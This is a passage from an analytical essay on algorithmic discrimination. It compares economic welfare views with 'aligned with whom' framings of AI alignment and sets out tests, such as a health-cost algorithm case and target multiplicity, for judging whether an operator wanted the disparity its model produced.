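The formula guarantees little unless the tool is extremely accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, half of each group is productive, and *w* is 0.5. The first factor then equals the share of applicants the tool misclassifies, and the second is 1/0.1 + 1/0.4 = 12.5. If the tool misclassifies 1 percent of applicants, the true positive rates can differ by up to 12.5 percentage points. At 8 percent, the limit is 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. It guarantees a difference below 5 points only if the tool misclassifies fewer than one in 250 applicants.

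The minority has 100 productive applicants. A tool that is right about 90 percent of 1,000 applicants makes 100 errors, and in the worst case those errors are that it rejects all 100 of these people. Actual tools will usually spread their errors more evenly, but the overall error rate alone cannot show that they do.

*R* also compares the employer with someone who sees *M* directly, not with someone who makes the best possible use of the application. An employer can therefore follow the most profitable rule available and still be far from the limit. In one of Kasy's examples, half the candidates in each of two groups pass a test. Everyone who passes is productive in one group, but only three-quarters are in the other. With a wage of 0.5, hiring everyone who passes is the most profitable rule, yet predictive parity fails by 25 percentage points. Kasy uses the example to warn auditors against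 seeing taste-based discrimination where there is none, but it also shows that predictive parity and profit are different goals away from the limit. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* similarly finds that hiring by a cutoff generally violates the formal definitions.

Kasy's claim therefore holds exactly for the swap test but only approximately for the other definitions. At realistic levels of accuracy, requiring equal error rates can cost an employer money for the benefit of applicants, so the requirement does more than restate the employer's interests.

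Kasy lists several reasons why real tools fall short of the limit. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the real one. For example, a health care algorithm predicted medical costs instead of medical need and gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Employers usually see results only for people they hired, and training data are always finite. These are largely the specification and learning errors that the alignment view relies on, so the two sides disagree more about how much of the harm such errors explain than about whether they occur.

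He thinks that if firms maximize profit and predict well, biased prediction is probably not a central cause of racial inequality. There are reasons to doubt that firms predict well in hiring. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that he knows of no vendor of hiring software that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that scores video interviews, they found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face sharply raised the score of the same video. Scoring candidates on such details does not help an employer find good workers.

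### Fairness or welfare

Kasy calls the approach behind the swap test the fairness paradigm, in which unequal treatment needs a justification. He prefers the welfare paradigm, in which an algorithm is judged by how its decisions change the welfare *Y* of the people they affect. Each person has one level of welfare with the job or loan and another without it. Society's welfare is an average E[*v*(*Y*)], where *v* can rise more slowly as *Y* increases, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

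Suppose Lakisha and Emily each earn $40,000, the prediction about care duties was correct, and Lakisha spends $15,000 a year on care, which leaves her $25,000. A promotion would raise either woman's pay by $10,000. If *v* is the square root of the money each woman has left, in thousands of dollars, promoting Emily adds √50 − √40, or about 0.75, and promoting Lakisha adds √35 − √25, or about 0.92. If the company can promote only one of them, this calculation favors Lakisha, although the company would earn $5,000 less than if it promoted Emily.

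The calculation leaves out the company's $5,000 because it counts only the employees. Kasy allows for a mixed standard that also gives some weight to the decision maker's profits. But someone has to choose that weight, whose welfare counts, and how to measure it, and Kasy offers no formula for these choices. Measurement is also hard. If the company never promotes anyone below 50, it has no data on how promotion would affect them.

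The welfare paradigm reveals harms that fairness definitions miss. Kasy objects that those definitions allow any inequality that follows "merit", apply to one decision at a time, and leave out inequality within a group. Whether this promotion counts as fair does not depend on a second job that already goes to Emily's relatives, or a third refusal that Lakisha receives elsewhere. More accurate prediction can also improve fairness by these definitions while making people's treatment more unequal. If a health insurer learns to predict a disease from public information, it can refuse everyone likely to get it, and the refusals become more complete as the predictions improve.

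### A conflict between people

Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to AI in general. Building AI takes data, computing power, expertise and energy, and whoever controls these can decide what the system maximizes. In a January 2026 research brief, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy writes that AI is usually controversial "because the chosen objective itself is controversial", and seldom because it failed to reach that objective. For instance, some companies screen out job candidates who seem likely to join a union. A more accurate model would serve such a company better and harm more candidates.

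On this view, better engineering cannot resolve the conflict, because the people involved want different things. Kasy would give those affected a say in the objective. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality, he proposed first requiring by law that anyone who runs an automated decision system disclose its objective. Randomly chosen citizens could then debate the objective and possibly order a change. How much a disclosure rule would reveal about the car lender's late-payment label depends on how precisely the lender has to describe its target, since "We predict repayment" would hide the error.

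*Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), a review of the book in the socialist magazine Jacobin, states the view more strongly, calling an algorithm's unfair mortgage denials to Black applicants "a design choice" and not a glitch. This conflates the claim that a lender chose the disparity, as the owner who bars Black customers does, with the claim that it chose an objective, such as profit, that produced a disparity nobody chose. Kasy's model supports the second claim, but establishing the first requires evidence about what a particular lender knew and wanted.

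The MIT economist David Autor largely agrees with Kasy. In his review of *The Means of Prediction* (2026), he calls Kasy's shift of focus from human–machine conflict to conflict among humans "almost self-evidently correct" and praises him for rejecting a "value alignment" framing that treats harms as engineering failures. Autor cites Elon Musk's explanation that the chatbot Grok produced Nazi propaganda because it was too compliant with users, and compares it to the Wizard of Oz telling people to ignore the man behind the curtain. Grok is a harder case for this view than Facebook's pursuit of clicks, because Facebook profits from clicks, while it takes more evidence to show that Grok's owner wanted those posts.

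Autor's criticisms are mild. He expects readers to be skeptical of democratic remedies, given the state of Western democracies. He also notes that Kasy doesn't fully address whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power generally. The broader reading seems natural for discrimination, because people would make the same complaint about a company's policy whether a model or loan officers carried it out.

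Autor quotes Kasy's claim that it matters little which learning algorithm someone uses for a given prediction problem, because "they will all give roughly the same predictions". This claim is a weak point in the argument, because two hiring tools can each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants but misjudge different people, and one may reject far more qualified minority applicants. The philosopher Juncheng Tao raises a related problem in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (2026). A large neural network may rely on hidden proxies or accidental correlations that nobody could infer from its stated objective. Even publishing the network's weights may not reveal them. Kasy's account works best when the objective largely determines the behavior, which is not the case when the behavior comes from learning errors. Tao also points out that Kasy's book mostly covers predictive models, with little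 on systems that generate text.

### What the focus on bias leaves out

Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He considers it close to a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because fairness belongs to the whole process by which an institution makes decisions. He asks readers to imagine that the recidivism score COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. Narayanan argues that researchers' focus on racial disparities has kept them from asking whether this is unjust, though he does not insist that it is.

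Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson have questioned the objective itself. They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents disliked even short jail stays so much that the researchers concluded detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. Making COMPAS's errors equal across races would not answer this objection.

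Narayanan calls fairness work in hiring "a bandage for a bandage". Vendors advertise that their software has passed a bias audit, while nobody outside the company checks whether it can identify good workers. Even a tool that scored candidates at random would pass many such audits. Narayanan argues that such a tool would still demean people by making their livelihoods depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use these tools to fill retail and call center jobs and rarely to hire the engineers who build them, a difference that an audit of a single tool cannot detect.

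This poses a problem for Kasy's hiring model, which assumes that employers want the most productive workers. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor suspect that many employers don't much care whether the software works. Ordinary interviews are poor at identifying good workers anyway, and automated screening is cheap and provides a legal defense. If they are right, a tool that chooses candidates by bookshelf serves its buyer's goal even though it doesn't do what was advertised. That would still be faithful execution, though of a different objective than the one Kasy assumes. Their suspicion is a hypothesis about motives, and testing it would require evidence from particular employers.

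Narayanan also gives an example in which the objective seems to have been to cut costs. In 2016 Amazon used data to decide which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery, and reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in one of those neighborhoods. Narayanan surmises that a cost-saving rule produced this result because of segregation, incomes and shopping patterns. He considers the result unjust, but thinks democratic politics, not a fairness formula, should determine how far Amazon should go in correcting for the country's past. He concedes that the focus on discrimination has helped hold companies to account, and that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms.

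### Operators who change their systems

Operators sometimes seem surprised by their models and pay to change them, which is odd if models usually do what their operators want. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements after complaints of discrimination. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women. A British police force revised a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. These operators seem to have been correcting systems that weren't doing what they wanted.

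Narayanan, who lists all three, replies that none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Kasy's economic explanation is that a profit-maximizing company will adopt ethical measures only for show or because they pay, for example by heading off lawsuits, boycotts or regulation. On this account, a company that repairs its model after a lawsuit is still pursuing profit, but has learned that discrimination costs more than it thought.

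This fits Facebook, which changed its system under a legal settlement. It fits Amazon less well, because the company had already abandoned its screener when Reuters revealed it. It also needs some adjustment for a police force, which earns no profit. Outside pressure doesn't prove that the surprise was false, since managers may first learn what their model does from a lawsuit or a newspaper story. And Kasy's view can't be tested if every repair counts as a response to pressure and every failure to repair as indifference. An operator's actions after it knew about the disparity, but before anyone forced it to act, are better evidence.

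Both sides also assume that the operator had a settled goal. Narayanan doubts this, drawing on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that administrators usually discover how much they value one thing against another by choosing between actual policies, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for a policy to match. A lender may likewise have no view on how much profit it would give up to serve the district until it sees the refusals and what preventing them would cost. When its managers then say they never wanted the refusals, they may be describing a preference they have only just formed.

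## The view that the answer depends on whose goals count

Both explanations so far treat the operator's wishes as the natural standard for judging a model. A third position instead treats "aligned" as a relation, like "near", that means little until someone specifies what the model is aligned with. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: ‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, hold that anyone who claims alignment has to specify what someone is trying to align, and with what. On this view, a credit model can be aligned with the lender that owns it and at the same time misaligned with the people it refuses.

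### One screener, three Teds

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two can differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. Korinek and Balwit count unfair discrimination against job and loan applicants as an externality.

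Two invented cases illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a résumé screener and wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The screener still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in the old records. This is a failure of direct alignment because the screener does what Ted was trying to prevent. Mark builds a recommender that maximizes engagement on a social network. When he learns that it sharply increases political polarization, he changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment because the recommender achieves the goal Mark gave it but harms other people.

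Korinek and Balwit then change Mark's story so that he is dismayed by the polarization. The same recommender now counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark specified too narrow a goal. They don't vary Ted's wishes in this way, but one easily could.

| What Ted wants | Direct alignment | Social alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Good hires and no racial bias | Fails | Fails |
| More hires like the company's past ones, with no interest in race | Holds | Fails |
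| A white workforce, without a written rule that would prove it | Holds | Fails |

The software and the rejected applicants are the same in every row, so nobody can establish direct alignment by inspecting the software alone.

Korinek and Balwit also divide direct alignment into steps. An operator has to work out what it wants and convey this to the system, which then has to turn it into actions. They place Ted's failure at the last step, but the screener faithfully copied the records Ted gave it, so the failure arguably lies just as much in what he conveyed. They acknowledge that the steps are hard to separate in practice.

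### Three axes and three ideals

LaCroix begins with what economists call the principal–agent problem, the trouble that can arise when a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a client does to a lawyer. With AI, misalignment can then arise along three axes:

- **Objectives:** the system pursues a proxy that tracks the principal's real goal poorly.
- **Information:** the principal cannot see, predict or verify what the system does.
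- **Principals:** several parties have a stake in the system, and their goals conflict.

LaCroix sorts the parties into "shareholders", meaning everyone who builds, deploys, regulates, uses or profits from a system, and "stakeholders", meaning everyone it affects. The groups can overlap, but LaCroix expects the most serious misalignment where they don't.

Improving a system on one axis may leave it unchanged or worse on the others. Police departments that use software to predict crime presumably want to reduce it. The software learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. Heavily patrolled neighborhoods produce more arrests, so the predictions lead departments to send more patrols there. The residents bear most of the harm but have the least access to the model and the least power to correct it. A better proxy for crime would fix the objective without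 giving the residents any more access or power.

LaCroix concludes that the idea of a complex system being aligned with everyone in every respect is incoherent, and would instead ask whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The word "enough" is a problem because LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when the goal is complex. If designers could reliably measure the gap between proxy and goal, they could build a better proxy, and they use a poor one because they can't. How much misalignment to accept therefore depends on a judgment about which errors matter and to whom.

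Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the word "alignment". Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it competently does what its developers or users want. Under social judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. Takeover avoidance concerns future AI that might pursue harmful goals and resist human control. The ideals also differ in what they apply to, since task reliability applies to measurable behavior, while social judiciousness applies to a system together with the institution around it.

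To compare these schemes, suppose that chasing payments that arrive on the tenth costs the car lender more than the district's borrowers bring in. The late-payment label is then more profitable than a label for full repayment. The managers have counted refusals by race, and they keep the model for the profit.

| Scheme | Standard | Verdict on the profitable lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Balwit | Direct alignment | Aligned |
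| | Social alignment | Misaligned, if society broadly agrees that the savings do not justify the refusals |
| LaCroix | Objectives | Aligned with the lender |
| | Information | Adequate for the lender, which has the counts; poor for applicants, who see one letter each |
| | Principals | Misaligned with the applicants |
| Jha and colleagues | Task reliability | Aligned |
| | Social judiciousness | Misaligned, if the refusals worsen racial inequality |
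| | Takeover avoidance | Does not apply to a credit model |

The schemes largely agree once the standard is fixed. They also suggest the main claim Jha and colleagues make, that a system can improve by one standard while getting worse by another. For example, better forecasts of lateness can shut out the district more completely.

### Which of the lender's wishes?

Even if the lender is the principal, we still have to choose what the AI should be aligned with, because a person's instructions, intentions and interests can conflict. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possibilities. The last column applies them to the original lender, which wanted to find people who would repay.

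| Aligned with | The system does | The lender's system |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Predicts late payment and refuses the district |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Predicts failure to repay and accepts the district's good customers |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | Copies past loan decisions, including prejudiced ones |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Takes the pay dates into account |
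| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | Does whatever benefits the lender most |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | Treats applicants fairly, by someone's definition of fairness |

Each step down the list corrects some errors, but a harmful objective can survive most of the steps. Gabriel notes that intentions can be unethical and that some preferences are malicious. Better information doesn't necessarily help, because, as David Hume argued, full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal. An owner who knows everything about the district's borrowers might still not want Black customers. Appealing to interests doesn't rule out harm either. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal, and the same is true of profitable discrimination.

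The applicants' preferences can also be a poor guide, because people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little, an observation Gabriel cites from Amartya Sen. If residents of the district have stopped applying for loans, a system that learns from their behavior could infer that they don't want credit.

Gabriel favors aligning AI with values, which allow for rights, justice and some direction by the operator. But values "as defined by the individual or society" may be the owner's or the public's, so the question of whose goals count remains open.

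### Is everything misaligned with someone?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, argues that people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, which makes it very hard to align AI with "humans in general". This could make the third position uninformative. If a lender's excellent model takes customers from a rival, it is misaligned with the rival. If every model is misaligned with someone, it hardly seems worth reporting that the lender's model is misaligned with the applicants it refuses.

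Korinek and Balwit reply that a socially aligned system only has to respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees, which they call a partial ordering, even if some people are dissatisfied. Suppose the public ranks four lending policies: (A) the profitable late-payment label, (B) the repayment label, (C) equal approval rates for every race, and (D) refusing all Black applicants. One third of the public ranks them A, B, C, D, another third B, C, A, D, and the rest C, A, B, D. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority voting can't pick a winner among those three. Yet everyone puts D last. A lender that chooses D is therefore socially misaligned, but these rankings give no basis for saying the same of a lender that chooses A, B or C.

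This answers the objection about the rival, because society generally accepts lawful competition even though competitors lose by it. It also settles the case of the owner who bars Black customers. It helps less with the case of the profitable lender. Korinek and Balwit say society generally agrees that people should not "actively" discriminate against minorities, and they list avoiding bias among its settled norms. But people dispute whether an unintended and profitable disparity counts as bias, as the lawsuits over the CFPB's 2026 rule show, and the concept of social alignment can't settle cases on which society doesn't agree.

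*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines misalignment in terms of four parties, the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favors one of them at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society and benefits nobody. The original late-payment label fits the last description, since it made the lender lose good customers and the district lose its loans. Some discrimination is therefore misaligned by almost anyone's standard. The profitable lender's model does benefit someone, so whether it is misaligned depends on what counts as disproportionate. The study would settle that using principles of justice and rights that come out of a fair public process, which moves the disagreement to the choice of principles.

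One commenter on Miller's post proposed the simpler limit that an AI should obey the relevant human authority, subject to international human rights law. Another objected that human rights law is so weakly enforced that an AI following it rigidly would itself be a drastic change.

### A technical word for a political dispute

A different complaint is that the third position defines "alignment" so broadly that it covers ordinary injustice. Nyrup (2026), in a review of *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. LaCroix's scheme would treat the child as a stakeholder in a problem about delegating tasks. Nyrup replies that the child delegated nothing, and that her complete exclusion from such decisions is a central part of the injustice. A refused borrower is closer to the system, since it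 scores her, but she didn't delegate anything to it either.

Nyrup suggests reserving "value alignment" for the objectives axis. The original lender's model would then be misaligned, while the profitable lender's would be aligned but unjust. According to Nyrup, LaCroix's 2025 textbook places bias and fairness on the objectives axis. That placement fits bias caused by a bad label, but the profitable lender has no such error to correct. Its conflict with applicants belongs on the principals axis.

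The choice of words has political effects. Miller predicted in the discussion of the post that arguments over what counts as aligned would become a fight over which elite group's political philosophy prevails, citing concern about algorithmic bias as an example. Kasy, from a very different political direction, objects that talk of alignment presents a conflict of interest as an engineering fault. Jha and colleagues agree that the many meanings of "alignment" can hide moral disagreements behind technical-sounding terms. For example, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe biased algorithms as "social value misalignment" because they conflict with fairness or with "what we as a society want them to do". The "we" in that phrase leaves out people who want the disparity or are content to profit from it.

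This criticism is strong against someone who only calls a model "misaligned", but much weaker against someone who calls it misaligned with the applicants, because the second claim identifies what the lender's critics and defenders disagree about. Korinek and Balwit introduced their terms for this reason, complaining that common definitions of alignment refer to "our" goals without specifying whose they are.

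### Different answers call for different remedies

If the model is misaligned with the lender, the lender has a reason to fix it, and better labels, data or training may be enough. If it is aligned with the lender but misaligned with applicants, Korinek and Balwit would rely on social pressure, laws, taxes or the right to sue. LaCroix matches institutions to each axis: regulators and liability rules to constrain objectives, audits and incident reports to spread information, and public consultation or democratic oversight to make more people's interests count.

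Some measures work in both situations. Korinek and Balwit recommend imposing certain norms directly on AI systems, such as a requirement to be unbiased. Such a requirement restrains an operator that doesn't care about bias and alerts a well-meaning one like Ted to a mistake he hasn't noticed. They add that it is easier to establish whether an algorithm is biased than it was with individual loan officers.

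Fixing the wrong problem can make things worse. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by unrepresentative training data from harms caused by powerful people using AI for their own ends. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems, including IBM's, were less accurate for darker-skinned people, and IBM had tested such software with the New York police. More varied training photos would reduce the errors, but they would also give the police a more effective tool, which is a problem for anyone who objects to how the police would use it.

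Knowing who the principal is helps in choosing a remedy, but it doesn't settle who the principal should be. Gabriel would leave that to a fair process that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and argues in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that appeals to human intentions are the wrong kind of justification. LaCroix replies that even a process everyone accepts leaves poor proxies and hidden systems in place, and that people with more power and expertise will have more influence over the process.

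Duties may also come from the relationship between the parties. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies offering AI assistants owe their regular users loyalty and care, much as a trustee does, because they invite users to rely on them. These duties apply even if no user comes to harm. But the car lender never undertook to act in its applicants' interests, so a refused applicant could not claim loyalty from it on this basis. She would have to appeal to discrimination law, or to a moral standard the lender may not share.

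## How to tell an unwanted disparity from an accepted one

Two lenders can use the same software and refuse the same applicants for different reasons. One doesn't know that its model turns away the district's good customers, and would scrap it on finding out. The other knows and keeps the model because it is profitable. Proponents of the alignment view expect most operators to resemble the first lender, while Kasy expects most to resemble the second. Four tests help distinguish the two kinds of operator.

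| Test | Points to an unwanted disparity | Points to an accepted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Records: what did the operator write down as its purpose? | A purpose or limit, written before launch, that the model violates | A purpose that the model serves, with no limit on the disparity |
| Disclosure: what did the operator do once it knew? | Changed the system at its own expense before anyone forced it to | Kept the system, or changed it only under threat |
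| Optimization: what happens to the disparity as the model gets better at its own objective? | It shrinks | It persists or grows |
| Alternatives: was there an equally useful model or target with a smaller disparity? | The operator looked for one and adopted it | The operator knew of one and kept the original |

The optimization test is less decisive than the table suggests. A disparity that shrinks probably came from a learning error, but one that persists could come from a harmful objective, a bad label that the operator would gladly replace, or differences between groups that predate the model. Someone who thinks alignment depends on whose goals count would make no prediction about any of the results. They would treat all four tests as evidence about the operator alone, and could still call the model misaligned with the applicants.

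### What operators write down and what they do next

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that software should make discrimination easier to prove, provided the law requires operators to store every component of a system, including the training data. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or may not know it. With a model, an investigator can check the records to see which outcome its developers chose for it to predict. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. Without such safeguards, the paper warns, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

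The operator's files show what it specified, which may differ from what it wanted. Passi and Barocas found that staff rarely debate the ethics of a target, so most operators will have no memo about disparities, and the lack of one proves little. They also point out that an employer could choose a target because it stands in for race or sex, and that this would be hard to establish if the target looked neutral. An employer who did this carefully would leave no sign of it in the records. The most useful records are those that could constrain or embarrass the operator, such as a limit it set on the disparity before launch or a count of refusals by race.

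Once someone tells the operator about a disparity, ignorance no longer explains why it continues. On the alignment view, the operator will treat the disparity as a defect, whereas on Kasy's view the operator will repair it only if doing so is profitable. An early, voluntary and expensive repair is therefore good evidence that the disparity was unwanted. However, few repairs are entirely free of pressure, because whoever reports a disparity to a company can usually report it to a newspaper too.

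An operator can also avoid the disclosure test by never finding out whether a disparity exists. If staff offer to count refusals by race and managers decline, that is some evidence that the managers would accept a disparity if they found one.

### Splitting a disparity into choices

To work out where a disparity comes from, Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms. The "screener" scores applicants. The "trainer" uses past data to find the screener that best meets some objective. People decide which outcome the trainer predicts, which inputs it allows, and how it trains the screener, including on which sample. Any of these choices can produce a disparity. So can the screener's direct use of race or sex, or a difference that arose outside the system, such as worse schools for one group of college applicants.

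In one of their examples, teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students, so a model that predicts college grades partly from letters may underrate those students. Removing race from the data doesn't help, because the model can learn that Black students earn better grades than their letters suggest only if the data includes race. Correcting the error would mean using race, which discrimination law often requires decision makers to ignore.

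Kleinberg and colleagues call this decomposition "enormously difficult", even though they think algorithms make it easier. One difficulty is that the choices interact. For example, the car lender might have both of its earlier problems, the late-payment label and only 20 past loans from the district.

| | 20 past loans from the district | 500 past loans from the district |
|---|---|---|
| Late-payment label | Refuses the district: 12 of 20 paid late | Refuses the district: 300 of 500 paid late |
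| Repayment label | Refuses the district: 3 of 20 failed to repay | Approves the district: 20 of 500 failed to repay |

Correcting the label or adding loans changes nothing on its own, but doing both brings the estimated risk below the 10 percent cutoff. So there is no single answer to how much of the disparity the label caused, and a lender that wanted to keep its label could truthfully report that replacing it made no difference.

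Finding plausible causes is also hard. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. After a lecture on how each stage of building a model can cause harm, the students had trouble connecting harms to causes. One team said a child welfare tool treated Black families differently because it recorded only three racial categories, although this could not plausibly have caused the disparity.

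### A health program that predicted costs

The best-documented example of these tests comes from health care, because researchers had a commercial algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with data on patients' later health. US hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital that used the algorithm to choose whom to enroll. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

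The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. It predicted each patient's medical spending for the next year and did not use race. At the score that qualified patients for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty makes it harder to get care and partly because of how doctors and Black patients interact. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The disparity was therefore not a learning error, and more training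 on the same target would not have removed it.

The vendor's usual measures would not have revealed the problem either because, as Passi and Barocas note, accuracy figures look fine when the training and test data contain the same labeling error. Extra inputs could even make such a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health program to examine the choice of inputs. Distance from a clinic, for example, might improve predictions of spending because people who live far away see doctors less often, but using it would push sick people in remote places further down the list.

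Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The last three columns give the percentage of all patients' costs or conditions that came from the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions |
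|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients above the cutoff. The study's more widely quoted figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation that did not train a model on a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally sick.

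Whether these alternatives were equally useful depends on what the hospital wanted. If it wanted to find the sickest patients, chronic conditions were the better target. The program also aimed to save money, which makes the cost target look more like faithful execution, but even a hospital that cared only about savings had a reason to change the target, which suggests a specification error. Such programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they raise spending on things like primary care. Predicting avoidable costs would have found more of the spending that the program could prevent, and would have raised the Black share by half.

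The vendor's response supports this reading. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then tried a target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version, which is weaker evidence than if they had already done so.

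UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, was more defensive in public. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, New York regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, and called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the complaint. It added that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most, but doctors had corrected little of the disparity. The patients enrolled at the hospital were 19.2 percent Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health.

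All of this is evidence about the vendor, but the hospitals were the operators. The vendor's willingness to change the target does not show how the hospitals would have reacted.

### When several targets are reasonable

An operator with several defensible targets cannot claim that its purpose forced it to choose a particular one. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, developed a way to measure how much the choice matters. The operator trains one model for each of *K* targets and puts the predictions on a common scale. It then scores each person *x* with a weighted average,

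α₁ŷ₁(*x*) + α₂ŷ₂(*x*) + … + α*ₖ*ŷ*ₖ*(*x*), summed over all *K* targets,

where ŷ*ₖ* is the prediction for target *k*, and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. If there is room for only a fixed number of people, the operator takes those with the highest scores. Multi-target ambiguity is the proportion of people whose selection depends on the weights.

For example, suppose the car lender can make one more loan and rates two applicants from 0 to 100 for full repayment and for punctuality. The applicant from the district gets 90 and 40, and an applicant from elsewhere gets 70 and 80. If repayment has weight α and punctuality has weight 1 − α, their combined scores are 40 + 50α and 80 − 10α, so the applicant from the district gets the loan if α is above two-thirds. The goal of lending to "good borrowers" does not determine α.

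Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to a partly synthetic, public version of the health data. Ambiguity was nearly 5 percent across the three targets, but only about 1 to 2 percent across models that predicted a single target almost equally well. Switching between single targets changed the Black share of the selected group by more than 10 percentage points, while most measures of the costs and illnesses captured changed by less than 5. The weighting that selected the most Black patients put 95 percent on chronic conditions and 5 percent on total costs.

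The researchers also looked for "stable" people, who are either selected under every weighting or rejected under every weighting. When the program had room for 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting. Decisions about stable people seem less arbitrary, because no other mix of these targets would have changed them. But if every target understates the needs of the same group, some of its members will be rejected under every weighting.

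Multiplicity, the existence of many respectable targets, makes it more believable that a disparity was accidental, since an operator that tried only one target may have happened on a harmful one. It also gives an operator that wants a disparity many ways to produce it. Once an operator has compared the targets, it can no longer describe its choice as purely technical.

### What keeping the worse model reveals

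The alternatives test is easiest to apply when the operator has two finished models. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans a year, choosing from 4,000 applicants in a disadvantaged group and 16,000 others. Under Model A, the disadvantaged group's approval rate is 0.72 times the others' rate, and 5.0 percent of loans default. Under Model B, the ratio is 0.85, and 5.1 percent of loans default.

| | Model A | Model B |
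|---|---|---|
| Loans to the group | 1,525 | 1,753 |
| Loans to others | 8,475 | 8,247 |
| Defaults | 500 | 510 |

If each default costs the lender $6,000, model B costs $60,000 more per year and moves 228 loans to the group, or about $260 per loan moved. A lender that knows this and keeps A has shown that it values moving each loan to the group at less than $260, but not that it wants the disparity, since it might have switched if the cost had been $5 per loan. A lender that never looked for B has shown much less, perhaps only that it didn't think the search was worth the effort.

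If B had *fewer* defaults than A and the lender still kept A, lower losses could not explain the decision. The lender might have kept A out of prejudice, as in Becker's test for taste-based discrimination, or because replacing a working system is expensive.

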